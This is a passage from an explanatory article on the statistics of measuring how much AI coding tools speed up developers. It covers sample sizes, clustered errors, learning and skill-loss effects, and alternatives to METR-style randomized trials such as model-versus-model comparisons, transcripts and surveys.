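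|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 36 | 72 | $3,600 | $10,800 |
| 1.22 (about 20%) | 150 | 300 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| 1.1 | 650 | 1,300 | $65,000 | $195,000 |

In the first trial, Becker and colleagues told developers that METR would pay each of them for only about 40 hours of development. Measuring all 57 developers in the second trial to within 20% would have cost about $855,000 even at the lower rate.

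Partial pooling somewhat reduces the number of tasks needed, to about 110 if τ is known to be 0.2 and the group average is known precisely. Detecting a very large effect also takes far fewer tasks than measuring it precisely. If AI doubles someone's speed, 25 tasks give an 80% chance of a significant result, but if it saves them 20% of their time, they need about 240 tasks for the same chance.

Time is an obstacle as well as money. Domenic Denicola completed 19 tasks in about a month of weekends, and at that pace 150 tasks would take eight months. AI can change a lot in that time. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent's work was at least as good as a human's on 2.5% of projects, and that this share rose to 15.8% in under eight months.

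If AI's effect on a developer moved steadily from no change to halving their time during the trial, the trial would estimate a reduction of about 29%. That would overstate the effect of the tools used at the start and understate the effect of those used at the end. The developer could avoid this by using the same model throughout, but by the time its effect had been measured precisely, they might no longer want to use it.

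### Comparing two groups

Many of the interesting questions are about differences, such as whether AI helps more on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones. Suppose a trial has N tasks, half of them familiar, and both kinds are split evenly between AI and no AI. Leaving aside differences between developers, the standard errors are:

- 2σ/√N for the average effect over all the tasks.
- 2σ/√(N/2) for the effect on familiar tasks, which is √2 times as large because there are half as many tasks. The same goes for unfamiliar tasks.
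- 4σ/√N for the difference between those two effects. Their variances add, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again.

The difference therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, Gelman (2023) also assumes that the difference is half as large as the average effect, so its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as high. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so raising that ratio to the average effect's level takes 4² = 16 times as many tasks.

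A trial needs about 240 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting an average saving of 20%. If the true savings are 24% on unfamiliar tasks and 15% on familiar ones, it needs about 3,900 tasks to have the same chance of detecting the difference. With 240 tasks, that chance would be 10%.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the difference, as Gelman points out. If the effects in the two groups are 30 and 10 on some scale, the difference equals the average effect, and detecting it takes four times the sample needed to detect the average. If they are 40 and 0, the difference is twice the average, and detecting it takes no larger a sample. AI might well be very useful on some tasks and useless on others, so 16 could be too pessimistic here. But the difference would have to be large for a trial of METR's size to detect it.

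Comparing two kinds of developer, such as junior and senior ones, also doubles the standard error, which the spread between developers already makes larger. A trial with 16 developers would have 80% power to detect a difference between the two groups only if the ratio of time with AI to time without it were about 1.7 times as high in one group as in the other. The ratio would have to be 1.33 times as high with 57 developers, and 1.14 times as high in the 200-developer design.

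### Why a significant result in a small trial can mislead

Low power makes significant results less trustworthy as well as rarer, because in a small trial only an extreme estimate can be significant. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe two resulting errors:

- A *Type S* (sign) error is a significant estimate in the wrong direction.
- A *Type M* (magnitude) error is a significant estimate that is too large. The *exaggeration ratio* is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect.

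Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of their time, and they do 15 tasks. Their result is statistically significant only if they appear to save at least 47% or to take at least 87% longer, which happens in about 6% of trials. About one in six of those significant results wrongly shows AI slowing the developer down, and their average size is seven times the true effect on the log scale.

A group average is much safer, but the problem doesn't disappear. The table assumes a standard error of 0.079, as in METR's first trial, and considers four possible true effects on those 16 developers:

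| True change in time | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5% | 9% | 5% | 3.9 |
| +10% | 23% | Under 1% | 2.1 |
| +19% | 60% | Almost none | 1.3 |
| +30% | 91% | Almost none | 1.05 |

If the true slowdown was 5%, most trials like METR's would have found no significant effect, and the rest would typically have reported an effect of around 20%. The measured slowdown of 19% is therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. But a true slowdown of 19% would have produced METR's result more often than one of 5%, so this doesn't mean the true slowdown was 5%.

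Gelman and Carlin recommend choosing the assumed true effect from outside evidence, since a study's own significant estimate is likely to be too large. Their example is a survey in which attractive parents were eight percentage points more likely to have daughters, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Other research on sex ratios suggests a true difference well under one point. Even if it were a full point, 19% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and significant results would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average.

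A researcher who planned a trial using the 19% figure would calculate that about 400 tasks were enough for 80% power. If the true effect were +10%, 400 tasks would give only 34% power, and the trial would need about 1,300 to reach 80%.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes that these measures help people design or interpret studies. It favors testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum worth caring about, instead of whether it differs from zero. This makes sense for a company that would buy an AI tool only if it saved at least 5% of developers' time, but the test needs more data. If the true saving is 20%, about 410 tasks are needed to show that it exceeds 5%, compared with 240 to show that it exceeds zero.

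### Can the standard errors be trusted with only 16 developers?

All these calculations need a correct standard error. Recht (2025) objects in *Are developers finally out of a job* that METR's main regression treats the errors on different tasks as independent. They can be correlated if, for example, AI affects developers differently. If AI slows Dan down more than average, all the tasks he does with AI will tend to take longer than the regression predicts.

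Statisticians call a group of related observations, such as one developer's tasks, a *cluster*. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a simple formula for how much ignoring clusters understates the variance. If every cluster has M observations, the true variance is larger than the ordinary estimate by a factor of:

1 + (M − 1)ρ

Here ρ measures how strongly the contributions of two tasks by the same developer are correlated. If τ is 0.2, ρ is only about 0.025. With 15 tasks per developer, the true variance is about 1.4 times the ordinary estimate. With 250 tasks, it is about seven times as large, so the ordinary interval would be much too narrow. The extra variance matters only if the aim is to learn about developers beyond these 16.

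*Cluster-robust* standard errors allow for any pattern of correlation within a developer's tasks, as long as different developers are independent. But the analyst has to estimate the variance from only 16 clusters, one per developer. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests based on so few clusters can produce significant results far too often. They report that the most reliable version is usually the *jackknife*, which recalculates the result with each cluster left out in turn and estimates the error from how much the result changes. In METR's first trial, accounting for clusters hardly changed the interval. That is mildly reassuring, but 16 developers are too few to estimate the correction precisely.

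A *randomization test* avoids estimating a standard error. The analyst shuffles the labels as in the permutation test described earlier, but assumes that AI made no difference to any task. The analyst then counts how often the shuffled data show an average effect at least as large as the real one. This works even with few developers and strongly correlated tasks, because METR assigned the tasks by coin flip. But it tests only whether AI affected these tasks, not how AI affects developers in general.

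To generalize beyond METR's 16 developers, an analyst can estimate one effect per developer and randomly reverse the signs of those estimates. If the true average is zero and effects are spread symmetrically around it, positive and negative signs are equally likely. A crude version of this test counts only the directions of the effects. Twelve of the 16 developers appeared to slow down, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if both directions were equally likely. This isn't significant at the usual 5% threshold, though a test that also used the sizes of the effects would usually have more power. With five developers, even a unanimous result would have a p-value of 6%, so the test could never reach that threshold.

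The *wild cluster bootstrap* does something similar while keeping the full regression:

1. Fit the regression with the average effect of AI set to zero, and record how far each task's time is from the prediction.
2. Flip a coin for each developer. On heads, keep all of that developer's errors as they are, and on tails, reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Add these errors to the predictions to create an artificial dataset in which AI has no average effect. Estimate the effect of AI and divide it by its cluster-robust standard error.
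4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which that ratio is at least as far from zero as in the real data.

Reversing all of a developer's errors together preserves the correlation between them. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including this method in most analyses of clustered data. However, *Randomization Inference* (2024) cautions that with few clusters, the method's known guarantees require the clusters to be quite similar. METR's developers each completed 2 to 28 tasks and had different shares of AI tasks, so they may not be similar enough. With 16 developers, it is safest to report results from several methods and be suspicious of any finding that depends on one of them.

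### The cost of randomizing whole developers

Many developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, so a researcher might prefer to assign each person to a single condition. METR lists this as an option but notes that it has lower statistical power and would worsen the selection of developers.

Power falls because differences between people no longer cancel out. Let ω be the standard deviation of developers' average log times without AI, after adjusting for forecasts. The variance of the estimated average effect becomes:

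variance = 4ω²/J + 2τ²/J + 4σ²/(Jn)

The first term is new, and the second is twice as large as before because only half the developers reveal anything about how AI affects people. Suppose ω is 0.3, which means that about two thirds of developers take between 0.74 and 1.35 times as long as a typical developer with the same forecasts:

| Developers × tasks each | Smallest detectable saving, randomizing tasks | Smallest detectable saving, randomizing developers |
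|---|---|---|
| 16 × 15 | −23% | −40% |
| 57 × 14 | −13% | −24% |
| 200 × 20 | −7% | −13% |

A trial that randomizes developers instead of tasks would need about 200 developers to detect the same saving as a trial that randomizes the tasks of 57. The difference would be smaller if forecasts captured most of the variation between developers, as they seemed to in METR's first trial. With an ω of 0.1, the smallest detectable saving for 16 developers would be 28% instead of 40%.

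Timing people before the trial would also help. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (Pankratev, 2026) studies experiments at companies such as DoorDash, where a delivery zone switches between two treatments over time. In such experiments, predicting the variation that a group shares usually improves precision much more than predicting the noise in single observations. The same is true here. With 16 developers and an ω of 0.3, the standard error is 0.18. Halving ω reduces it to 0.13, while halving σ reduces it only to 0.17.

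### What buys the most precision?

The best improvement depends on whether the aim is to measure the average or one person. This table starts from 16 developers doing 15 tasks each, with the researcher randomizing tasks:

| Change to the trial | Standard error of the average effect | Tasks needed to measure one person to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.094 | 150 |
| Forecasts correlate 0.8 with actual times, not 0.6 | 0.078 | 83 |
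| Matched pairs of tasks that share half the remaining noise | 0.076 | 74 |
| Twice as many tasks per developer | 0.076 | 150 |
| Twice as many developers | 0.067 | 150 |

Adding developers is the best way to make the estimate of the average effect more precise. But each developer needs some time regardless of how many tasks they do. Becker and colleagues report that participants spent up to five hours on calls, training and listing tasks. If each developer needs five hours of overhead plus two hours per task, a trial reaches a given precision in the fewest total hours with about ten tasks per developer. METR's average of 15 takes only about 3% more hours, and 40 tasks each would take almost 40% more.

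Improving the forecasts is the second priority for estimating the average speedup, because it takes little effort, and the first priority for estimating an individual's speedup. If forecasts have a correlation of r with the log of actual time, they leave 1 − r² of its variance unexplained. Raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.8 reduces the unexplained share from 64% to 36%, so the trial needs 44% fewer tasks for the same task noise. Developers could forecast more carefully, or researchers could combine the developers' forecasts with other information, such as how long similar tasks took. It is unclear how much forecasts can improve, because some bugs are hard in ways that nobody can foresee.

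Matching means finding two similar tasks and flipping a coin to decide which one allows AI. It could help as much as better forecasts, but only if the paired tasks are alike in ways the forecasts don't capture. Matching on forecast length alone isn't enough, since the regression already adjusts for it. Good pairs are also hard to find. Becker and colleagues tried randomizing early tasks in blocks to gain statistical power, but dropped the method because developers' lists were too short. And when two tasks are similar, what someone learns on the first is more likely to speed up the second.

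METR's design already switches developers repeatedly between AI and no AI, so more repetition means more tasks. Switching by the week instead of by the task would let people settle into each way of working, but tasks in the same week share deadlines, moods and interruptions. If each week contains five tasks and a fifth of the variation in log time is common to the whole week, Pankratev's formula implies that the trial needs twice as many tasks. It needs even more if some weeks contain many more tasks than others.

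A trial with a fixed number of tasks therefore can't be ideal for measuring both the average saving and the effect on each developer. With 2,400 tasks, a researcher could recruit 240 developers to do ten tasks each and reliably detect an average saving of about 8%, but would learn almost nothing about any one of them. If the researcher instead divided the tasks among 16 developers, the trial could measure each one's effect to within 20%, but it could reliably detect an average saving for developers in general only if that saving were at least about 14%.

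## Do developers gain more from AI as they learn to use it?

The sample sizes above mostly assume that AI's effect on a developer stays the same during a trial. If people get better at using AI with practice, a trial of beginners will understate how much AI helps someone who uses it every day. Practice probably does help, but neither of METR's trials can show that.

### The first 50 hours

Most of the 16 developers in METR's first trial had already spent tens to hundreds of hours with AI models, but only seven had used Cursor, their main AI tool in the trial. Becker and colleagues looked for signs of learning in three ways:

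- They compared developers who had used Cursor before with those who hadn't. Both groups slowed down by similar amounts. Earlier experience with chatbots or with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the developer types, made no visible difference either.
- They left out each developer's earliest AI tasks, up to the first eight. The slowdown hardly changed.
- They grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had spent in Cursor by then, counting use before the trial. There was no clear trend over the first 50 hours, but beyond 50 hours AI appeared to save time.

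All of these checks could easily miss a modest improvement. Comparing seven developers with nine can reliably detect only a very large difference. Leaving out eight AI tasks per person removes most of the AI data, because the developers averaged 8.5 each. Even comparing the early half of all 246 tasks with the late half would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if it were as large as a change from a 49% slowdown to a 5% time saving.

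The checks therefore suggest that a few days of practice do not turn a slowdown into a large speedup, though developers could still have been improving more gradually.

### The developer with more than 50 hours

The gain beyond 50 hours comes from one developer. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* (2026) puts it at around 25%, while The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* puts it at 38%, the same figure as for Quentin Anthony, and warns that one person isn't representative of 16.

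Long practice may have made this developer faster with AI, but so might a project that suits AI unusually well, or a knack for noticing early when the AI is stuck. Every task beyond 50 hours belongs to this person, so no analysis of those tasks can separate the effect of practice from other differences between developers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who find a tool useful tend to use it more. To detect learning, researchers would need to follow several developers past 50 hours and measure AI's effect on each of them before and after that point.

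The developer's 25% time saving could also be due to chance. If they did 15 tasks, all after 50 hours of using Cursor, that saving would be only about 1.4 standard errors from the average slowdown. A second developer has since corrected their Cursor hours, so more than one person may have passed 50 hours.

### Was inexperience the reason for the slowdown?

Simon Willison, a software engineer who writes about AI tools, suspects that the trial mainly demonstrated a learning curve. Willison thinks that getting a large benefit from AI takes much more practice than most people expect. Anthony thinks that others used the tools badly, which is consistent with this explanation. Another participant says that, outside the trial, they used to get distracted by social media while the AI was working. They later discovered that Cursor can play a sound when it finishes, and expected this to save them a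 lot of time.

Others doubt that inexperience explains much. Sean Goedecke, who also writes about software, cites the flat results over the first 50 hours. Domenic Denicola's employer had rules that kept him from using most AI tools at work, and he was new to Cursor's agent mode, in which the AI edits files and runs commands itself. He found it easy to learn, and instead blames the size of his project and the unreliability of the AI. Becker and colleagues thought the developers were about as good at using Cursor as the researchers themselves. The expert forecasters also knew that many participants were new to Cursor and still predicted a large speedup, so a steep learning curve would have surprised them too.

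These views are partly compatible, because someone can learn to operate an agent in an afternoon and still take a year to learn which tasks to give it. Denicola himself thinks developers could get more from the tools by taking time to write custom rules and instructions, which wasn't worth doing for only nine tasks. Becker and colleagues also think it plausible that AI tools have a high skill ceiling, but they list poor use of AI among the factors they couldn't reach a conclusion about.

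### Returning developers in the second trial

Ten developers from the first trial took part again in late 2025, so they had at least several more months in which to practise. METR's results allow two comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference in log effect | Standard error | Difference in the ratio of time with AI to time without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers against new ones | −0.16 | 0.16 | 15% lower | 37% lower to 16% higher |
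| Returning developers against all 16 in the first trial | −0.37 | 0.16 | 31% lower | 50% lower to 5% lower |

The gap between returning and new developers is only one standard error, and it isn't really a comparison of experienced AI users with beginners, because by late 2025 a new recruit could have spent as much time with coding agents as a returning developer. The only experience that set all the returning developers apart from the new ones was having already taken part in METR's trial. Some new developers also worked on smaller and less mature projects, where AI might help more.

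The change since the first trial is larger, at about 2.3 standard errors, but the developers had better tools as well as more practice, and we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each. A comparison group measured at both times without extra practice would have shown how much came from the tools alone. The new developers can't be that group because nobody measured them in early 2025.

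Six people also dropped out between the trials. Suppose that τ, the spread between developers, is 0.2, and that the ten who returned were the ten whom AI helped most. Their average effect in the first trial would then have been about +6% instead of +19%, which would account for roughly a third of the change. If AI enthusiasts stayed away instead, as METR fears, the bias would hide part of the improvement. Comparing the same ten people in both trials would remove this problem but would not separate the effect of practice from that of better tools.

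### Habitual users in a larger experiment

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide much stronger evidence that experience with AI matters. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In late 2024, about half of them added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI and some without. The median time was 30.7% lower with AI, a speedup factor of about 1.4. For habitual AI users, the reduction estimated with a statistical model was 55.9%, a factor of about 2.3.

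Borg and colleagues didn't randomize who used AI in this part of the experiment. Volunteers could join the AI group only if they said they used AI habitually and preferred working with it. Letting people work in their usual way made them less likely to break the rules, but it also meant the groups differed before they started. The researchers call these results observational and say they don't support causal claims.

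The estimate for habitual users is also uncertain because it comes from 16 people who all used AI, so nobody knows how long they would have taken by hand. The model adjusts for how well people said they knew Java, and assumes that habitual users would otherwise have taken as long as anyone else. If they would have taken 30% less time even without AI, because they are keener or more practised programmers, then AI reduced their time by about 37%, not 55.9%. The reduction could also be larger than 55.9% if they are slower programmers than the model assumes, which is possible because the AI group contained more Java beginners.

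Tool choice could also explain some of the habitual users' apparent advantage, since seven of the nine people who used Cursor were habitual users and it may be a better tool. The times are also rough, because nearly half of all participants took breaks or didn't finish in one sitting, and the researchers replaced many recorded times with people's own estimates to the nearest half hour. Only about a third of those assigned to the task submitted a working solution.

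Working faster with AI doesn't seem to have made the code worse. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers randomly gave 75 new developers a solution written with or without AI and asked them to extend it by hand. The median time was 136 minutes for solutions written with AI and 173 minutes for those written without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How learning distorts a comparison within one person

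As a developer in a trial like METR's learns, their times can change both with AI and without it. Suppose that a typical task takes someone 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, and consider what a trial would measure a year later:

| What has changed | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| The developer has got better at using AI | 100 | 60 | −40% |
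| The developer has got worse at working without AI | 133 | 80 | −40% |
| The developer has got better at both | 75 | 60 | −20% |

A trial that compares a developer's time with AI to their time without it can show the same −40% whether the developer has learned to use AI well or has forgotten how to work without it. Only in the first case does the developer finish sooner than before. Becker and colleagues raise the second possibility about their developer with more than 50 hours in Cursor. If a developer improves equally with and without AI, the trial shows no change, even though they may have learned those skills from AI.

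This can also happen within a few days. If an agent explains an unfamiliar part of the code on Monday, the developer may fix a bug there faster by hand on Tuesday, which makes AI look less useful. If the agent wrote that part and the developer never read it, fixing the bug by hand may take longer, which makes AI look more useful. This carryover leaves the measured speedup unchanged only when it changes times with and without AI by the same proportion.

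Loss of skill probably can't explain the whole change between METR's trials. To do so, the returning developers would have had to become about 45% slower without AI, which is implausible for people who know their projects so well. A 10% slowdown is more plausible, and would make a tool with no effect appear to save them 9% of their time.

### Randomized evidence on lost skills

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI gets in the way of learning. In their trial (also described on Anthropic's website), 52 developers who knew Python used Trio for the first time. Trio is a library, or collection of ready-made code, that helps programs do several things at once. Half the developers could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

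According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67% (p = 0.01). The biggest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

Participants' results seemed to depend on how they used AI. Four who had the AI write everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may already have been better programmers.

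In the trial, people failed to gain a new skill, which doesn't show that AI users lose skills they already have. The quiz came straight after the task, so it doesn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. For METR's purposes, the result matters most when a task involves unfamiliar tools. A developer who first uses a new library with AI may later be slower with it without AI, which would increase AI's measured benefit.

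*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants. After using AI for 10 to 15 minutes, people did worse without it than those who hadn't used it. In the first experiment, people practised fractions with or without a chatbot, then tried three more problems unaided. Those who had used the chatbot got 57% right, compared with 74% for the others.

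Much of that gap may come from selection. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The analysis kept 97% of the AI group and only 74% of the others. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant. The remaining gap might reflect a brief loss of effort rather than skill, because the researchers removed the AI without warning and people earned nothing for correct answers. If developers also put in less effort just after switching from AI to a no-AI task, that would inflate METR's estimates too.

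Other experiments had similar results. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which AI helped high-school students practise mathematics but left them worse at it unaided. A version that guided students largely avoided this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which used logic puzzles, people asked for AI help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse after it was removed.

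None of these trials followed experienced professionals for the months it would take to show that they lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from a non-randomized study in medicine. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found adenomas, a type of growth, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The study is at most a reason to check whether programmers also lose skills.

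### Trials that could isolate learning

The most direct test would be to randomly assign half the developers to several weeks of coaching with AI and the other half to none, then have everyone do tasks with and without AI. Both groups would use the same tools at the same time, so better models couldn't explain a difference between them. Timing the tasks both with and without AI would show whether coaching made developers faster with AI or just slower without it.

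Such a trial would have to be large, like any comparison between two groups of developers. With 57 developers doing 14 tasks each, it could reliably detect the effect of coaching only if coaching lowered the ratio of time with AI to time without AI by at least about 25%.

A company could also stagger access to a new coding agent, randomly choosing which teams get it in January, March and May. In June, all the teams would be using the same version, but they would have had about five, three and one months of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a similar rollout for AI that checks people's work, with regular tests in which the tool is taken away. It also suggests separately randomizing training to see whether replacing lost practice prevents a decline in unaided performance. A single test with 200 cases would be too imprecise to detect the decline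 in the paper's example, so the tests would need many more cases or results pooled across teams. Some teams would also have to wait months for a tool they want, and they might use something similar in the meantime.

Researchers could instead measure the same developers repeatedly while keeping the AI model fixed, which would largely cancel out differences between people. If 57 developers did 14 tasks at the start and another 14 six months later, and all improved at the same rate, the trial could reliably detect a fall of about 16% in the ratio. The tasks should come from a common pool, and each developer should do them in random order. Using developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty, as METR does, would be risky. Developers who know they have become slower without AI will forecast longer times, so the adjustment could hide the loss.

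A fixed model would soon be out of date, but researchers could add the newest model at the end of the study and randomly assign tasks to the old model, the new model or no AI. The change in the old model's speedup over six months would show the effect of practice, and the gap between the two models at the end would show how much the new one adds for practised users. Companies often change or withdraw their models, so the old model should be one that researchers can download and keep.

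## What can be measured when few people will work without AI?

Most of the trials described so far need people who will do some of their work without AI, and such people are getting harder to find. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists in its survey rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

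When METR announced in February 2026 that it would redesign its productivity trial, it listed six other ways to study the question. Each avoids some of the second trial's problems and makes others worse:

- Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. People may accept a few days of restrictions when they would refuse several months, so fewer of them should stay away or hold tasks back. But each person completes fewer tasks, which makes individual effects even harder to measure.
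- Fixed tasks that the researcher sets. Developers can't hold back tasks they didn't choose. But a task that suits every participant can't depend on years of knowledge of one project, and AI may help least on work that does.
- Randomizing whole developers, so that each person uses AI for all their tasks or for none. This gives people less reason to withhold particular tasks but, as noted earlier, it has less statistical power and probably worsens the selection of developers.
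- Observational data, such as transcripts of people's sessions with coding agents. Nobody has to give up AI, so the data can cover the heaviest users, but they contain no comparison. METR notes that Claude Code writes about 4% of the code changes on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. That shows how much people use the tool, not how much time it saves them.
- Questionnaires. These can reach people who would refuse any trial, but they rely on each person's guess about how they would have worked without AI.
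- Evaluations of what AI agents can do alone. Nobody has to work without AI, but the results don't show how much time an agent saves a person, and automated tests can make agents look too good. METR's *Notes* describe a check on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that recent agents wrote and that passed its tests.

### Recruiting people who haven't adopted AI

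Researchers can also avoid refusals by recruiting people who don't use a tool yet and giving it to some of them. In March 2026, Anthropic recruited social scientists who hadn't adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code. It then surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects, but they didn't submit or post more papers.

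The two groups didn't differ much in how they worked. Of the researchers with access, 34% used AI for cleaning data, compared with 25% of the control group. The figures for data analysis were 42% and 35%. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering a coding agent to researchers, many of whom already use some form of AI. The effect of using the agent could be much larger. If the offer led a third of the researchers to use an agent and changed nothing for the rest, an average increase of 14% in projects would mean an increase of about 42% for that third.

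It isn't clear how much the extra projects are worth. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so more papers may follow. But the agent may make projects easier to start without making them easier to finish.

The main drawback of this design is that it leaves out the people keenest on AI. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted coding agents. They produced more research than the others, but they had chosen to adopt the tools and may have been more productive anyway. As adoption spreads, the remaining non-adopters will also become less typical of their profession.

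### Comparing one AI model with another

In METR's November 2026 pilot, all participants worked on speeding up the same fine-tuning script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task, so participants couldn't choose an easier one or withhold a hard one, and neither group could get harder tasks by chance. Differences in participants' skill still add some noise to the comparison.

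Participants with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast, taking 45% less time. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud published the result as a research note, a format METR uses for unpolished work and reviews less thoroughly than its main research. The result also comes from a single optimization task, which is a narrow sample of what AI researchers do.

The factor of 1.8 depends on where the researchers make the comparison. Suppose a script takes 60 minutes to run at first. People with an old model reduce this to 32 minutes after four hours of work and to 30 minutes after eight. If people with a new model reach 30 minutes after four hours, they have worked twice as fast, even though their script takes only two minutes less to run than the other group's at that point. When progress on a task slows down, a small advantage in the result can produce a large speedup factor, so it is useful to know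 both how much time was saved and how much better the result was.

Counting only active human time, as the pilot did, also leaves out the time when the model works alone. That makes sense for measuring how much human labour AI replaces, but a project could need half the human hours and still finish on the same day. How far each model gets without a person also matters, because if a model could do the whole task alone, the hours in such a study would mostly reflect how long people chose to stay involved.

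A fixed task can give a useful estimate of the average speedup with fairly few people if the effect is large. When each person does the task once, half of them with each model, the standard error is 2s/√J, where J is the number of people and s is the standard deviation of log time between people who use the same model. If s is 0.5, about 23 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a speedup factor of 1.8, but detecting a factor of 1.2 takes about 240. This design can't measure any one person's gain, however many people take part.

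### Can researchers link these comparisons in a chain?

The pilot's 1.8-times speedup is for Fable 5 relative to Opus 4.6, so it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.8 times their unaided speed, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.4 times as fast.

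People would probably mind using last year's model for a day much less than working without AI, so researchers could, in principle, compare each new model with the previous one. They could then multiply the speedups to estimate the total, as long as someone had once compared the first model with no AI.

The multiplication is correct if every comparison uses the same tasks, similar people and the same standard for finished work. The tasks are the hardest part to keep constant. As models improve, researchers will want harder tasks, and those are often the ones where the older model didn't help. In this invented example, the new model is better only on the hard task:

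| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with old model | Hours with new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A researcher tests the old model on the easy task and finds a speedup factor of 2 over working without AI. A year later, another researcher compares the new model with the old one on the hard task and also finds a factor of 2. Multiplying the results gives a factor of 4 for the new model over no AI, but the true factor is 2 on both tasks. If the first study had used the hard task and the second the easy one, the product would have been 1, as if the new model didn't help at all.

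Errors also build up along the chain. If each of four comparisons has a standard error of 0.2 on the log scale, their product has a standard error of 0.4, and its 95% interval extends by a factor of about 2.2 in either direction. If each comparison overstates the speedup by 10%, the product overstates it by 46%.

*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes avoiding the chain by estimating once how long each task in a fixed set takes without AI, then timing people on those tasks with each new model. For example, someone might estimate that a basic JavaScript interpreter takes 80 hours to write without AI. If the set had 50 tasks that took an hour each on average with AI, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field like AI research.

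Every speedup would then depend on the original estimates. If the interpreter really takes 40 hours without AI, not the estimated 80, every model's speedup on it is half as large as it seems. This error cancels out when researchers compare two models, so the method is better at showing whether AI's help is growing than how large it is. The tasks would also have to stay private, or their solutions could end up in later models' training data.

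### What transcripts can show

A transcript of a session with a coding agent records what a person asked for and what the agent did. Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff, all from January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced software engineer without AI, and Deng divided these estimates by the time people actually spent.

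The resulting time savings factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. Deng calls them a "soft upper bound" and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

The main reason is that people might not have done the same work without AI. Epoch AI notes the same limit for its Codex estimates. Suppose someone spends an hour getting an agent to make an interactive chart that would take 13 hours by hand. The factor is 13, but if they would otherwise have made a simple chart in two hours, AI saved them one hour, not 12.

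The factor also covers only the tasks people did with Claude Code. If AI makes someone 13 times as fast at tasks that used to take 10 hours of a 40-hour week, those tasks now take less than an hour. The other 30 hours are unchanged, so the whole week's work speeds up by a factor of only about 1.3.

The choice of comparison may inflate the factor further. METR's judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would take, but a staff member who already knows the code might be faster.

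The bound is "soft" because the judge could also guess too low, and the factor could then understate the time saved. Epoch AI also treats its judges' estimates as noisy, so it takes the median of several and sorts the results into broad ranges. Researchers could test a judge on tasks that people have done without AI, such as the 110 no-AI tasks from METR's first trial. If the judge's estimates were consistently too high or too low, researchers could correct for that, though the correction might not hold for very different tasks.

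Transcripts are attractive for studying individuals because there are so many of them. METR had an average of about 760 per person, compared with about 15 tasks per developer in its first trial. With so many transcripts, random errors in the judge's estimates largely cancel out, so luck probably doesn't explain the difference between a factor of 1.5 and one of 13. But the difference may reflect what each person uses AI for, rather than how much it helps them with their job. Someone who uses agents for big side projects will get a higher factor than a colleague who uses them for small fixes to essential code.

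### What workers report

METR's survey from early 2026 relied on people's own judgement. Its 349 respondents included 129 PhD students and academics, 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 managers or founders. They had been programming for an average of 12 years but had used AI agents for only seven months.

METR asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, compared with 3 times for speed.

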